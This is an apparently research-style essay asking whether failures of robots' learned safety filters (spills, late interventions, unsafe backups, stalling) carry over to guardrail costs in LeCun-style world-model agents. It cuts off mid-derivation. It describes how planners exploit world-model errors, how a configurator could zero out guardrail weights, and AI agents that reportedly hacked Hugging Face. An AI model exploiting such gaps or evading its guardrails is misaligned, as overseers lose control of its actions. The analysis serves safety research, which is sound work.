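# What robotic safety-filter failures imply for guardrail costs over general AI world models

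## What is a guardrail cost, and how is it like a robot's safety filter?

A guardrail cost is a fixed term in the objective of an AI agent that plans its actions. The agent predicts the outcome of each candidate plan, scores those outcomes, and carries out the plan with the lowest total cost. Part of the score measures progress on the task. The guardrail cost is a separate part that stays the same for every task and is meant to raise the total cost of unsafe outcomes. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, is the best-known advocate of building general AI agents this way.

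A guardrail cost closely resembles a robot's safety filter, a module that checks each action the robot is about to take and replaces it if its predicted result is unsafe. Engineers have recently built filters that make these predictions with a learned model instead of equations of motion, and they have recorded where those filters fail. How far these findings apply to a general agent depends on how similar the two designs are, down to their formulas.

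### From camera picture to action

A kitchen robot has to carry a full mug of coffee from the counter to a table where someone is sitting. Its camera takes ten pictures a second, each with about a million pixels. An encoder compresses each picture into a latent state, say, two hundred numbers that capture where the mug is, how far it tilts and how fast the arm is moving. The robot's world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a possible action. LeCun and Manyika (2026) summarize this as "state, action, next state" in *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation.

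The compression is deliberate, because much of what a camera records, such as the steam above the coffee, is unpredictable in detail, and a model that tries to predict all of it does badly. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas without tracking the position of each molecule. But a cost term computed from the latent state can respond only to what the encoder has kept.

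A planner proposes a sequence of twenty small arm movements, runs the world model forward twenty times, and adds up the cost of the twenty predicted states. Then it changes the sequence to lower the cost and tries again. The horizon is twenty steps, or two seconds, so a spill at step twenty-five adds nothing to the sum. Once the planner settles on a sequence, the robot performs only the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again. In this example the task objective is the distance between mug and table, and the guardrail cost is a term that rises when coffee leaves the mug in a predicted state.

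Control engineers have used this scheme for decades and call it model-predictive control. Dawid and LeCun (2023) point out in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that the new element is learning the predictive model.

### LeCun's architecture

The position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) scales the scheme up into a design for a general agent. A perception module (the encoder) estimates the state of the world, and the world model predicts future states. A cost module turns each state into a single number, which LeCun calls energy and describes as the agent's "discomfort". An actor searches for the action sequence with the least total energy. A short-term memory stores states along with their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

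The cost module has two halves. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired, and no training changes it. The critic is trainable, and its job is to predict what the intrinsic cost will be later on. Each half is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

$$C(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_{j=1}^{l}v_j\,TC_j(s)$$

Here $s$ is a state, the $IC_i$ are the fixed intrinsic terms, the $TC_j$ are the critic's learned terms, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are weights. The planner sums $C(s)$ over the predicted states up to the horizon and looks for actions that make the total small.

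LeCun's list of intrinsic terms for a robot begins with things a sensor can measure, such as excessive force on the body, dangerous heat and low battery charge. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the proposal for a general audience, adds "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints". The list in the paper also includes social drives, such as finding the pain of humans unpleasant. No sensor measures human pain, and it is disputed whether anyone can write such a drive as a fixed formula.

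LeCun proposes steering behaviour through a cost because this is more robust than writing out what the robot should do in each situation. A prescribed behaviour breaks when conditions change in a way the programmer did not foresee, but an agent with an objective can find a new way to satisfy it. If the usual path to the table is blocked, a robot that minimises spilled coffee will look for another path on which the coffee stays in the mug. LeCun adds that the intrinsic cost has to be immutable to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors".

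Three details of the paper qualify that immutability. First, although training cannot alter the terms $IC_i$, the configurator sets their weights $u_i$ so that the agent can attend to different subgoals at different times. A spill term whose weight is zero remains in the architecture but has no effect. LeCun recommends a simple reweighting for the intrinsic cost because, he argues, anything more complex could make the agent's basic drives hard to control, "including cost terms that implement safety guardrails". He leaves open how the configurator should learn its job, which he calls the most mysterious part of the proposal. A designer could prevent the configurator from changing the guardrail weights, and this would not obviously harm the rest of the design.

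Running the world model far ahead takes a lot of computation, so the agent uses a critic to estimate costs in the distant future. The agent stores past states with the intrinsic cost that followed each one, and trains the critic to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and the stored value. In the mug example, the hard-wired term scores the next two seconds and the critic estimates the cost of everything after that. A guardrail against slow harms would therefore depend mostly on the critic, which is the trainable part of the cost module.

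The paper also gives the agent two ways of acting. In Mode-2, which is slow and deliberate, the planner works as described above. In Mode-1, which is fast and reactive, a policy network maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the world model or the cost. LeCun wants agents to move skills from Mode-2 to Mode-1 by training the policy network to copy the actions that planning produced. A guardrail cost therefore shapes the policy network during training but does not check its actions when the agent runs in Mode-1.

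The phrase "guardrail objective" became prominent later. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), a set of slides for a Harvard lecture, splits the cost into a task objective, which measures the distance to the goal, and a guardrail objective, defined as "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The task cost applies to the final predicted state, and the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way. This division is sensible because a robot could pour half a mug's contents over someone's arm and still reach the goal of putting the mug on the table.

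In the slides, the model can produce several possible futures because the world is not fully predictable, and the planner can prepare for the worst of them or for their average. If the model gives a one per cent chance of a scald with a cost of 100, an average-case planner counts 1 and a worst-case planner counts 100. The slides also describe a hierarchy of planners, with guardrail terms at every level. In LeCun's example of a trip from an office at New York University to Paris, the upper level works with states such as "at the airport" and gives subgoals to a lower level that deals with taxis and street doors. A limit on joint force can't be applied to a state like "at the airport", so each level would presumably need guardrails defined on its own states.

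### The proposal since 2025

LeCun has kept to this idea. In a Paris talk in February 2025, he said that AI systems should be "controllable and safe by design not by fine-tuning". *AMI not AGI?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, transcribes part of the talk. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, and developers use it to make large language models behave. LeCun's complaint, which he repeats in the conversation with Manyika, is that no set of examples can cover the endless supply of possible questions. The planner computes a guardrail cost afresh for every plan, including plans that resemble nothing in any set of examples. This is probably the best argument for the proposal, but it depends on the accuracy of the predictions used to compute the cost.

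In November 2025 LeCun told Mark Zuckerberg that he was leaving Meta (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding (Tech Times, 2026, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*). Fortune (2025) reported that he would be executive chairman, that Alexandre LeBrun, founder of the health-technology firm Nabla, would be chief executive, and that the headquarters would be in Paris. AMI Labs describes on its website agents that predict the consequences of their actions and plan "to accomplish a task, subject to safety guardrails". The intended uses include industrial process control, robotics and healthcare. In remarks on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), LeCun called the approach "safer and, in a way, more controllable" than large language models and said the firm had prototypes with some common sense.

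LeCun's firmest wording dates from February 2026, when he replied to Yoshua Bengio's argument that advanced AI should be closer to a pure predictor without goals of its own. LeCun wrote that AI systems should have goals, and that by construction a system must fulfil the goal people give it and "*must* abide by the safety guardrail constraints". The blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply.

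By October 2026 LeCun was answering questions about real incidents. AI agents from OpenAI had hacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July. LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that such events were "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked and that their sandboxes were leaky and badly designed. In Seoul on 12 October he again blamed recent incidents on defects in existing protection and said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risk, according to a Chinese financial news report, 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026). Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a session in which he compared the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation.

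A guardrail cost is a term in an agent's own objective. The sandbox point is reasonable, but it concerns a different safeguard, a barrier around the agent. If the agents at Hugging Face did what people asked, then faithfully pursuing the objective gave no protection, and an objective-driven agent would have to rely on its guardrail terms being right. The aircraft comparison is more relevant, because aviation became safe as people built aircraft, watched them fail and corrected them. For guardrails over a learned world model, the closest record of this kind comes from robots.

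### The robot's safety filter

A safety filter starts from a failure set, the set of states that count as unsafe. For the kitchen robot, this could be every state with coffee outside the mug. A mug sliding off a tray has not spilled yet, but the arm may be too slow to save it. The filter therefore needs a number that reflects whether the robot can still avoid failure, not only whether it has already failed.

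Engineers get that number from a branch of control theory called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis. It begins with a margin function $\ell$, which is positive in safe states and negative in the failure set. The safety value $V$ of a state is then the worst margin that lies ahead if the robot acts as safely as it can from now on. *When World Models Lie* (2026) states it as

$$V(z_t)=\sup_{\pi}\,\inf_{s\ge 0}\,\ell\big(\xi^{\pi}_{z_t}(s)\big)$$

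where $\xi^{\pi}_{z_t}(s)$ is the state that the robot reaches $s$ steps after $z_t$ when it follows policy $\pi$. The infimum picks the worst moment on the path, and the supremum picks the policy whose worst moment is least bad. A negative $V$ means that failure is coming whatever the robot does.

Suppose the robot can carry the mug quickly or slowly. The predicted margins over four steps are 0.9, 0.9, −0.2 and 0.9 for the quick way and 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.4 for the slow way, so the lowest margins are −0.2 and 0.3. If these are the only two options, $V$ is the larger of those, 0.3, and the robot is safe provided it goes slowly. Adding up the margins instead would favor the quick way, 2.5 to 1.6, even though it leads to a spill. LeCun's planner does add up costs over time. A guardrail term that is zero in safe states and positive in unsafe ones would stop good steps from cancelling bad ones,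 but it would still be added to the task cost.

"Worst" in this definition refers to time. $V$ measures the worst moment in the futures the model predicts, so an accident the model does not predict has no effect on $V$.

Reachability analysis used to need either exact equations for the robot and its surroundings or a very good simulator. Neither exists for spilling liquid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) got round this by running the whole analysis inside a learned world model, with latent states in place of measured positions and speeds. The result is a latent safety filter. Its margin function is a classifier that people train on images with the failures labelled, so nobody has to write a formula for a spill. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*,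 give the equation that such a filter solves, the safety Bellman equation:

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\;\max_{a_t}V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}$$

The symbols are these:

- $z_t$ is the latent state at time $t$, the encoder's summary of what the camera sees.
- $a_t$ is an action open to the robot at that moment.
- $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the next latent state as the world model predicts it for that action. The hat marks it as a prediction.
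- $\ell(z_t)$ is the safety margin now, as the classifier estimates it.
- $\max_{a_t}V(\hat z_{t+1})$ is the safety value one step later if the robot takes its safest action.
- $\min$ keeps the smaller of the margin now and the best value to come, so a failure ahead carries back to the present.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1. It determines how strongly the future counts.

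Setting $\gamma$ below 1 makes repeated updates of $V$ settle on a single answer, which allows a reinforcement-learning algorithm to find it. But the discount can also give $V$ the wrong sign. Suppose the margin is 0.5 now and the best value one step ahead is −0.2, so failure is certain. With $\gamma=0.9$, the equation gives $0.1\times0.5+0.9\times(-0.2)=-0.13$, which is still negative and so still a warning. With $\gamma=0.5$, it gives $0.25-0.10=0.15$, which wrongly marks the state as safe. Values of $\gamma$ close to 1 keep this error small.

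The filter sits between the robot's task policy and its motors. The policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state, and the filter looks up $V$ for that state. If the value is above $\delta$, a small threshold that the engineers choose, the action goes through. Otherwise the backup policy takes over and picks the action with the highest safety value. For the mug, this might mean slowing down and levelling the tray. The filter needs no information about how the task policy works or what it is for. Seo and colleagues, for example, use theirs to safeguard a human operator playing Jenga through a robot arm.

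$V$ resembles LeCun's critic. Both are learned functions that take a state and predict trouble beyond the next step, and both can learn from futures simulated by the world model. But the critic in its simplest form estimates the intrinsic cost at some later time, given how the agent has been behaving, while $V$ estimates whether the agent can still avoid failure.

### Penalty, constraint and filter

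There are three common ways to add a safety term to an agent that pursues a task. Let $R(p)$ be the predicted task gain of a plan $p$ (the negative of its task cost) and $G(p)$ its predicted guardrail cost, where $G(p)=0$ if $p$ breaks no safety rule.

A weighted penalty puts both into one sum. The planner chooses the plan that maximises

$$R(p)-\lambda\,G(p)$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the guardrail. Suppose the quick way of carrying the mug has a task gain of 10 and a guardrail cost of 1, because it spills some coffee on the guest. The slow way has a gain of 4 and a guardrail cost of 0. With a weight of 5, the quick plan scores $10-5\times1=5$ and the slow plan scores 4. The planner chooses the spill. Nothing has malfunctioned: the prediction was right, the guardrail registered the harm, and the task outbid it.

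Raising the weight to 7 makes the quick plan lose, 3 to 4, but only for this errand. If the quick plan's gain rises to 20, say because the guest is in a hurry, it wins again, 13 to 4. A weight can be high enough for every task only if the gains of any two plans never differ by more than some $D$ and every real violation has a guardrail cost of at least some positive $g$. Any weight above $D/g$ then makes violations a losing choice. In the original mug example, $D$ is 6 and $g$ is 1, so any weight above 6 will do. The designer of a robot with one job can calculate such a weight. A general agent receives its tasks after its designers have finished, so they can't calculate $D$ unless they also cap how much any task may be worth.

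They can't just choose an enormous weight either. If the model gives even careful plans a one per cent chance of a spill, an average-case planner with a weight of 1,000 subtracts 10 from each plan's score. The slow plan then scores −6, and the highest-scoring plan is to leave the mug on the counter.

A hard constraint removes the bargaining. The planner solves

$$\max_p R(p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad G(p)\le 0$$

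and the quick plan drops out whether its gain is 10 or 10,000. Trouble comes when no plan qualifies. If the mug is already sliding, every predicted future contains a spill, and the constrained problem has no solution. The same thing happens if the constraint demands certainty from a model that never gives any. In practice designers then tolerate some small probability or amount of violation, and somebody has to pick it.

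With a separate filter, the planner chooses on $R(p)$ alone and the filter decides, one action at a time, whether the choice goes ahead:

$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } V(\hat z_{t+1})>\delta\\ a_{\text{backup}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predicted result of the task action $a_{\text{task}}$. The kitchen robot would set off quickly, because at first it can still slow down in time, and the filter would intervene near the point where it no longer could. A constrained planner would move slowly from the start. The filter restricts the robot less but depends more on $V$ being accurate near the safety boundary. It also covers the case of the sliding mug, because the backup policy does the best it can even when $V$ is negative.

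LeCun's writings do not settle on whether guardrails are penalties or constraints. The 2022 paper sums weighted penalties, and the Harvard slides have the agent find actions that minimise the task and guardrail objectives together. But his reply to Bengio describes constraints that the system must abide by, and the AMI Labs website uses "subject to", the language of constrained optimisation. The 2022 paper treats constraint satisfaction and energy minimisation as the same kind of reasoning. A constraint can be written as a penalty that jumps from zero to infinity at the boundary. But such a penalty gives a planner no slope to follow, and the architecture is built around smooth, differentiable modules so that gradients can guide the search. This is a practical obstacle, since LeCun allows for other search methods where costs are discontinuous. The published equations use the penalty version,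 though only the constraint version can guarantee that the system abides by its guardrails.

All three arrangements fail if the world model wrongly predicts that the quick plan spills nothing. $G(p)$ is then 0, so the penalty is zero at any weight, the constraint is satisfied, and $V$ is well above zero. The choice between penalty, constraint and filter determines how the system handles a danger the model has predicted. It doesn't help with dangers the model misses, and latent safety filters have already failed on dangers of this kind.

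The two designs also differ in ways that the formulas do not show. The people who build a latent safety filter label pictures of failures and train a classifier to find the boundary, while designers write LeCun's guardrail term by hand and then freeze it. Feedback may also be slower for a guardrail. When a Jenga tower falls, the engineers see it within seconds and can add the recording to the training data the same day. In healthcare, which AMI Labs lists among its fields, the harm from a bad plan might take months to appear and be hard to trace back to the plan.

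| | Guardrail cost in a general agent | Latent safety filter on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it judges | States that a learned world model predicts | States that a learned world model predicts |
| Scope | Any task and, in principle, any harm | One robot and a short list of failures |
| Who writes the safety term | Designers, by hand, as a fixed formula | A classifier learns it from failures that people have labelled |
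| Place in the agent | Inside the planner's objective | Between the task policy and the motors |
| If no safe plan exists | No module has this job | The backup policy takes over |
| Speed of feedback | Possibly months, with unclear causes | Usually seconds |

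## How have robots' learned safety filters failed?

Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy built the plain latent safety filter that most later failure studies start from. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, they tested it on a simulated toy car, simulated blocks and a real robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. It did well on all three, so the basic idea can work despite the failures found later.

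### What the plain filter did well

The toy car moves at a constant speed, can go straight or turn left or right, and has to avoid a round obstacle. The problem is small enough for standard numerical methods to compute the true safety value of every position and heading, so the experimenters can check a filter's judgements against the correct answers. The latent filter, which used camera images and the car's heading, correctly classified 97.6 per cent of states as safe or unsafe. A comparison filter that received the car's exact position classified 98.0 per cent correctly. From 250 starting points where escape was possible, the latent filter's backup policy kept the car safe 240 times and the comparison policy 246 times.

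In the block task, a simulated arm picks up a green block that stands between two red ones. It may touch and tilt the red blocks but must not topple them, so an ordinary collision rule would be useless. The task policy's training objective included a penalty for toppling, but the policy still learned to lift the green block even when that toppled a red one. As in the mug example, the reward for the task outweighed the penalty, this time in a working system. Across 50 starts, the policy toppled a red block in 36 per cent of runs. With the filter on, this fell to 20 per cent, and the robot finished the task in all the other runs. The filter could also detect a failure early. In one recorded sequence, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks were just starting to tip, and the blocks lay flat at step 28.

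For the test on a real arm, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad task policy to copy 100 demonstrations of a person lifting a bag of Skittles by its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. On an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, and 3 of those lost a single sweet. A second policy, trained on careful lifts, spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter was not preventing spills by obstructing the task.

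Nakamura and colleagues point out that the world model can predict failures only if its training data includes some. Spills appeared in 150 of the model's 1,300 training recordings.

### Four kinds of failure

Robot experiments have documented safety filters failing in four ways. A filter may fail to recognise a hazard, intervene too late, switch to a backup action that is itself unsafe, or block so many actions that the robot stalls.

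The plainest failure is to accept a hazardous action. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tip an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. They ran a pouring policy 50 times with a full bottle, without interference, and recorded the world model's predictions. For more than half of the action sequences that spilled rice, the model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent. It detected spilled rice almost perfectly once the rice was on the plate, but it relied on a camera, which could not show whether the bottle was full. With a touch sensor added to the gripper, the model gave only one of the spills a chance below 20 per cent.

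In the Skittles work, the filter intervened too late on an unfamiliar bag. Nakamura and colleagues replayed a lift they knew would cause a spill, and the filter stopped it even when they changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth. They then tried bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and have different weights, and two of the three varieties spilled. With one of those, the filter began to override the lift before any sweets fell, but failed to prevent the spill. They guess that the encoder recognised the new bag as a bag, but the part of the model that predicts motion had learned only how a Skittles bag moves. The filter waits to intervene until the robot is about to lose its last chance to avoid a spill, so if the model mispredicts the bag's motion, the filter intervenes at the wrong time.

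The best example of an unsafe backup also comes from Kim and colleagues. A robot holds a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax must not exceed 72°C. The task policy leaves the pan where it is, so the filter has to move it. A filter with a thermal camera lifted the pan in all 20 trials, while one with only an ordinary camera lifted it in 3. The camera-only filter failed because it took over and then left the pan on the heat. Slowness does not explain the difference, since this filter took over at a lower average temperature than the thermal one, though its timing varied a lot. The backup policy picks whichever action the model rates safest, and if the model has not learned that lifting the pan cools the wax, it rates lifting no safer than staying put. When the experimenters trained the model to reconstruct thermal images from ordinary ones, its backup policy lifted the pan every time, even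 though the robot still had only the ordinary camera.

In some conditions the robot failed more often with the plain filter than with no filter. Seo and colleagues attached the filter to a policy that had learned by imitation to pull a block out of a small stack, and failures rose from 44 to 51 per cent. With blocks of varied size, weight and friction, they rose from 58 to 62 per cent. In one sequence with the varied blocks, under a different task policy, the filter detected a falling block too late and then made abrupt movements that brought it down. Late detection and a bad backup can evidently occur together, since by the time a late filter acts, the robot is already in a state for which the backup policy may have had little training.

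Stalling is easy to miss if one counts only accidents. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze containing a block. A filter checked each planned action, and the ball braked whenever the filter refused one. They calibrated every filter to accept at most about 2 per cent of hazardous actions. Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals but hit a wall in 37 per cent of all episodes. Two of the filters nearly eliminated wall contacts, but the planner then reached only 39 and 32 per cent of the reachable goals. In 61 and 68 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball used up its 60 actions without reaching the goal or touching anything.

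Some of this stalling comes from filtering itself, since even a filter that received the exact position of the ball and the block stalled in 22 per cent of episodes. A latent filter with a separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, matched that figure and reached 72 per cent of the goals. The two filters that performed badly used latent states with almost no information about the block, so many safe actions scored the same as hazardous ones. A threshold strict enough to block the hazardous actions therefore blocked those safe actions too.

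In the rice experiment, stalling and accepted hazards had the same cause, which was that the camera could not see the rice. Changing the threshold at which the filter stepped in only changed whether this led to spills or to refusals. To bring spills down to a target of about 12 per cent, Kim and colleagues had to make the camera-only filter step in whenever the predicted chance of a spill reached 2 per cent. It then let through 14 per cent of the pours from a full bottle, but it also blocked 82 per cent of the pours from an empty one, which could not have spilled anything. The filter with the touch sensor let through the same share of spills and blocked 40 per cent of the harmless pours.

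### The UNISafe experiments

Seo and colleagues set out to fix one cause of these failures, which is that a world model can be badly wrong about situations missing from its training data. They show the problem with a toy car that has to avoid a circular region and a rectangular one. The training recordings never showed the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicted a drive into it, the predicted images showed the car reaching the rectangle and then jumping to a safe spot elsewhere in the arena.

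Such a jump does more damage than a blank would. The safety Bellman equation gives each state the value of the best action available there, so one wrongly rosy prediction is enough to raise it. Suppose the car's margin is 0.3 now, and it is already too close to stop: braking leads to a state with value −0.1. Driving on into the rectangle really leads to −1, but the model predicts a jump to a state with value 0.6. Leaving the discount aside, the correct value is

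$$V=\min\{0.3,\ \max(-0.1,\,-1)\}=-0.1$$

which is a warning. The filter instead computes

$$V=\min\{0.3,\ \max(-0.1,\,0.6)\}=0.3$$

and lets the car carry on. If it did intervene, its backup policy would choose to drive into the rectangle, because that action has the highest predicted value.

The remedy, called UNISafe, is to count unfamiliar predictions as failures. Alongside each predicted state the system keeps a number $u_t$, an estimate of epistemic uncertainty that it gets from the disagreement among several small predictors. The safety margin becomes

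$$\tilde\ell(z_t,u_t)=\min\{\ell(z_t),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u_t)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling constant. Once $u_t$ exceeds $\epsilon$ the second term is negative, and the state counts as unsafe however good it looks. In the example, with $\kappa=1$, $\epsilon=0.5$ and an uncertainty of 1.2 for the jump, the margin after the jump is −0.7 instead of something positive. Braking is again the best option, and $V$ is again −0.1. The rest of the equation stays the same, so the filter also learns to keep away from states that lead into unfamiliar territory.

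Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. This guarantees a limit on how often the system will flag familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not on how often it will let a dangerous situation through. They also point out that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation.

In a toy-car test with a round obstacle, both filters learned from 1,000 expert drives that stayed out of danger and 50 random ones. The plain filter classed 30 per cent of the unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5 per cent. From 181 difficult starts, with the car pointing at the obstacle, the plain filter's backup policy kept the car safe 63 per cent of the time and UNISafe's 82 per cent. The gap between the filters depended on the number of random drives. This was measured by balanced accuracy, the average of a filter's accuracy on safe and on unsafe states. With no random drives,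 the plain filter scored 0.50, no better than guessing, and UNISafe scored 0.84. With 500 random drives, both scored 0.97.

The block-plucking task is harder. A simulated arm has to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block comes to rest on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recordings and ran each filter from 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
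|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the plain filter, but successes rose by only four points, so most of the avoided failures became unfinished runs. The filter using a cruder uncertainty measure, which does not separate lack of knowledge from ordinary randomness, had the lowest failure rate in the table but fewer successes than having no filter. Whether it is the safest filter or just the most obstructive depends on how bad an unfinished run is. The filter trained only on successful runs treated every failure as unfamiliar and was much worse than UNISafe at preventing failures, so flagging unfamiliar situations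 was not a substitute for training on labelled failures.

In the last experiment, a real robot arm played Jenga, drawing one block from a tower and placing it on top. The training data held 720 recordings: 150 of random movement away from the tower, 480 successes and 90 failures. To test the filters, the experimenters replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each brought the tower down. The tower fell in 82 per cent of replays with the plain filter and in 8 per cent with UNISafe. An unsuitable threshold does not explain the gap, because the experimenters had given the plain filter a stricter one to compensate for its inflated safety values. But the blocks were always arranged in the same way, apart from small shifts in position. Seo and colleagues say that UNISafe cannot reliably protect a differently built tower, although it can recognise one as unfamiliar.

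### Limits of the evidence

Nearly all these failures come from papers that propose a remedy and use the failing system as the baseline. UNISafe, for example, was proposed as a remedy in 2025. In September 2026, *When World Models Lie* used it as a baseline, and it failed in a toy car on a slippery patch that the training data had not included. Researchers who want to demonstrate an improvement look for conditions in which the old method fails, and they will probably find some.

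This doesn't mean the failures are artefacts. Nakamura and Bajcsy, who built the plain filter, also co-wrote the UNISafe paper, so that team knew how to run the baseline. They also published the M&M's spills, an unflattering result for their own new method. John Cao and Somil Bansal at Stanford trained the plain filter afresh for their slippery-car paper, and it collided there too.

The percentages deserve much less trust than the failures themselves. Every Jenga replay used a sequence that had already toppled the tower once. The plain filter rescued about one in five of these sequences, so its 82 per cent failure rate is a poor guide to how often the tower would fall in an ordinary game. The toy-car results depend even more on which starts are counted. On the 181 difficult starts, UNISafe beat the plain filter by 82 to 63 per cent. Over all the roughly 10,000 starts from which escape was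 possible, the plain filter was slightly ahead, by 98 to 97 per cent. Either comparison alone would mislead a reader about how much UNISafe helps.

The samples from real robots are also small. With the camera-only wax filter, the robot lifted successfully in 3 of 20 trials, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from 4 to 39 per cent. Even 50 trials without a failure would be compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6 per cent, which is far too high for a machine that repeats a task all day. In the maze study, the results for the two designs that stalled most each come from one training run of one world model in one simulated environment.

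Experiments like these also stop well short of deployment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, distinguish four levels of evidence: whether the model predicts correctly, whether the planner then chooses well, what the machine does, and whether the system stays safe in prolonged use, through updates and failing sensors. The robot tests described here reach only the third level. Reports from deployed systems are rare, which could bias the picture either way, because companies have little reason to publish their accidents and researchers have little reason to write about a filter that works for a year without incident. Wang and colleagues also note that few studies trace a failure from the prediction to its consequence. Without such tracing, it is easy to blame the world model for a collision caused by a badly specified cost or an error in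 carrying out the action.

One clean case is enough to support the claim that a mechanism exists, and the wax experiment is close to one. The experimenters kept the robot and the task the same but changed what the world model had learned about heat, and the backup policy went from mostly useless to reliable. No attacker was involved, and nobody had written a bad safety rule. A general agent of LeCun's type would also choose actions by the safety of their predicted outcomes, so it could likewise fail to use a remedy that its world model hadn't learned. Advocates of guardrail costs should explain what in the design or training would prevent this.

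In block plucking alone, the plain filter's failure rate ranged from 30 to 62 per cent, depending on the task policy and the blocks. Because the rate varies that much within one simulated task, it can't sensibly be used to estimate how often guardrails would fail for an agent that manages a factory or advises a hospital. Likewise, a fall in toppled blocks from 36 to 20 per cent is no evidence that a general agent's guardrails would prevent nearly half of its accidents.

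Advocates of the proposal can fairly object that these world models learned from only a few hundred or a few thousand recordings, and that the toy car's plain filter caught up with UNISafe once it had enough random drives. Critics can answer that a few hundred drives cover a small arena with one obstacle, but nobody knows what equivalent coverage would be for an agent with no fixed list of tasks. Failure percentages aren't enough to resolve this disagreement, which requires an argument about each failure's mechanism and whether the conditions that produced it on a robot would still hold in a larger system.

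## Does stronger planning seek out the world model's errors?

A plan can have the lowest predicted cost because its outcome would be good, or because the world model wrongly predicts a good outcome. The planner uses only the predictions, so it cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses a plan because of the model's mistake.

The kitchen robot's model learned from recordings of normal carrying, none of which shows the arm whipping the mug round behind the guest's shoulder. The planner starts from an ordinary movement and tries variations, some of which could be unlike anything in the recordings. For these, the model's predictions are sometimes too pessimistic and sometimes too optimistic. The planner drops the movements with pessimistic predictions, keeps those with optimistic ones, and looks for still lower costs nearby. After a few rounds,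 it could settle on a very fast swing for which the model predicts no spill. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes the planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model", but ranking plans by their predictions is enough to cause this behaviour, without hostile intent or faulty code.

### A thousand unsafe plans

Suppose that every available plan would scald the guest, and that each has a true guardrail cost of 1. The world model predicts each cost with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3. The errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of each other. For any one plan, the prediction is right on average. But the planner picks the lowest prediction, and the lowest prediction falls as the number of plans grows:

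| Plans compared | Average lowest predicted cost | Chance that at least one plan scores below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 74% |

The plans are equally dangerous and the model is equally accurate in every row, so more search alone makes an unsafe plan look safe. The last column shows the effect on a hard constraint that admits only plans with a predicted cost below 0.1. The constraint stops a single unsafe plan 999 times in 1,000, but at least one usually gets through when the planner can try a thousand unsafe plans.

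Adding a safe plan gives limited protection, especially when there are many unsafe ones. If one plan has a true cost of 0 and the other nine are unsafe, an unsafe plan has the lowest predicted cost about 6 per cent of the time. With 999 unsafe plans, this rises to 46 per cent.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, a study of planning for self-driving cars, prove a general version. Let $J(a)$ be the predicted score of plan $a$, with higher scores better, $J^*(a)$ its true score and $e(a)=J(a)-J^*(a)$ the error. The planner chooses $\hat a$, while the best plan is $a^*$. Since the planner preferred $\hat a$, we know that $J(\hat a)\ge J(a^*)$, which rearranges to

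$$e(\hat a)\;\ge\;J^*(a^*)-J^*(\hat a)+e(a^*)$$

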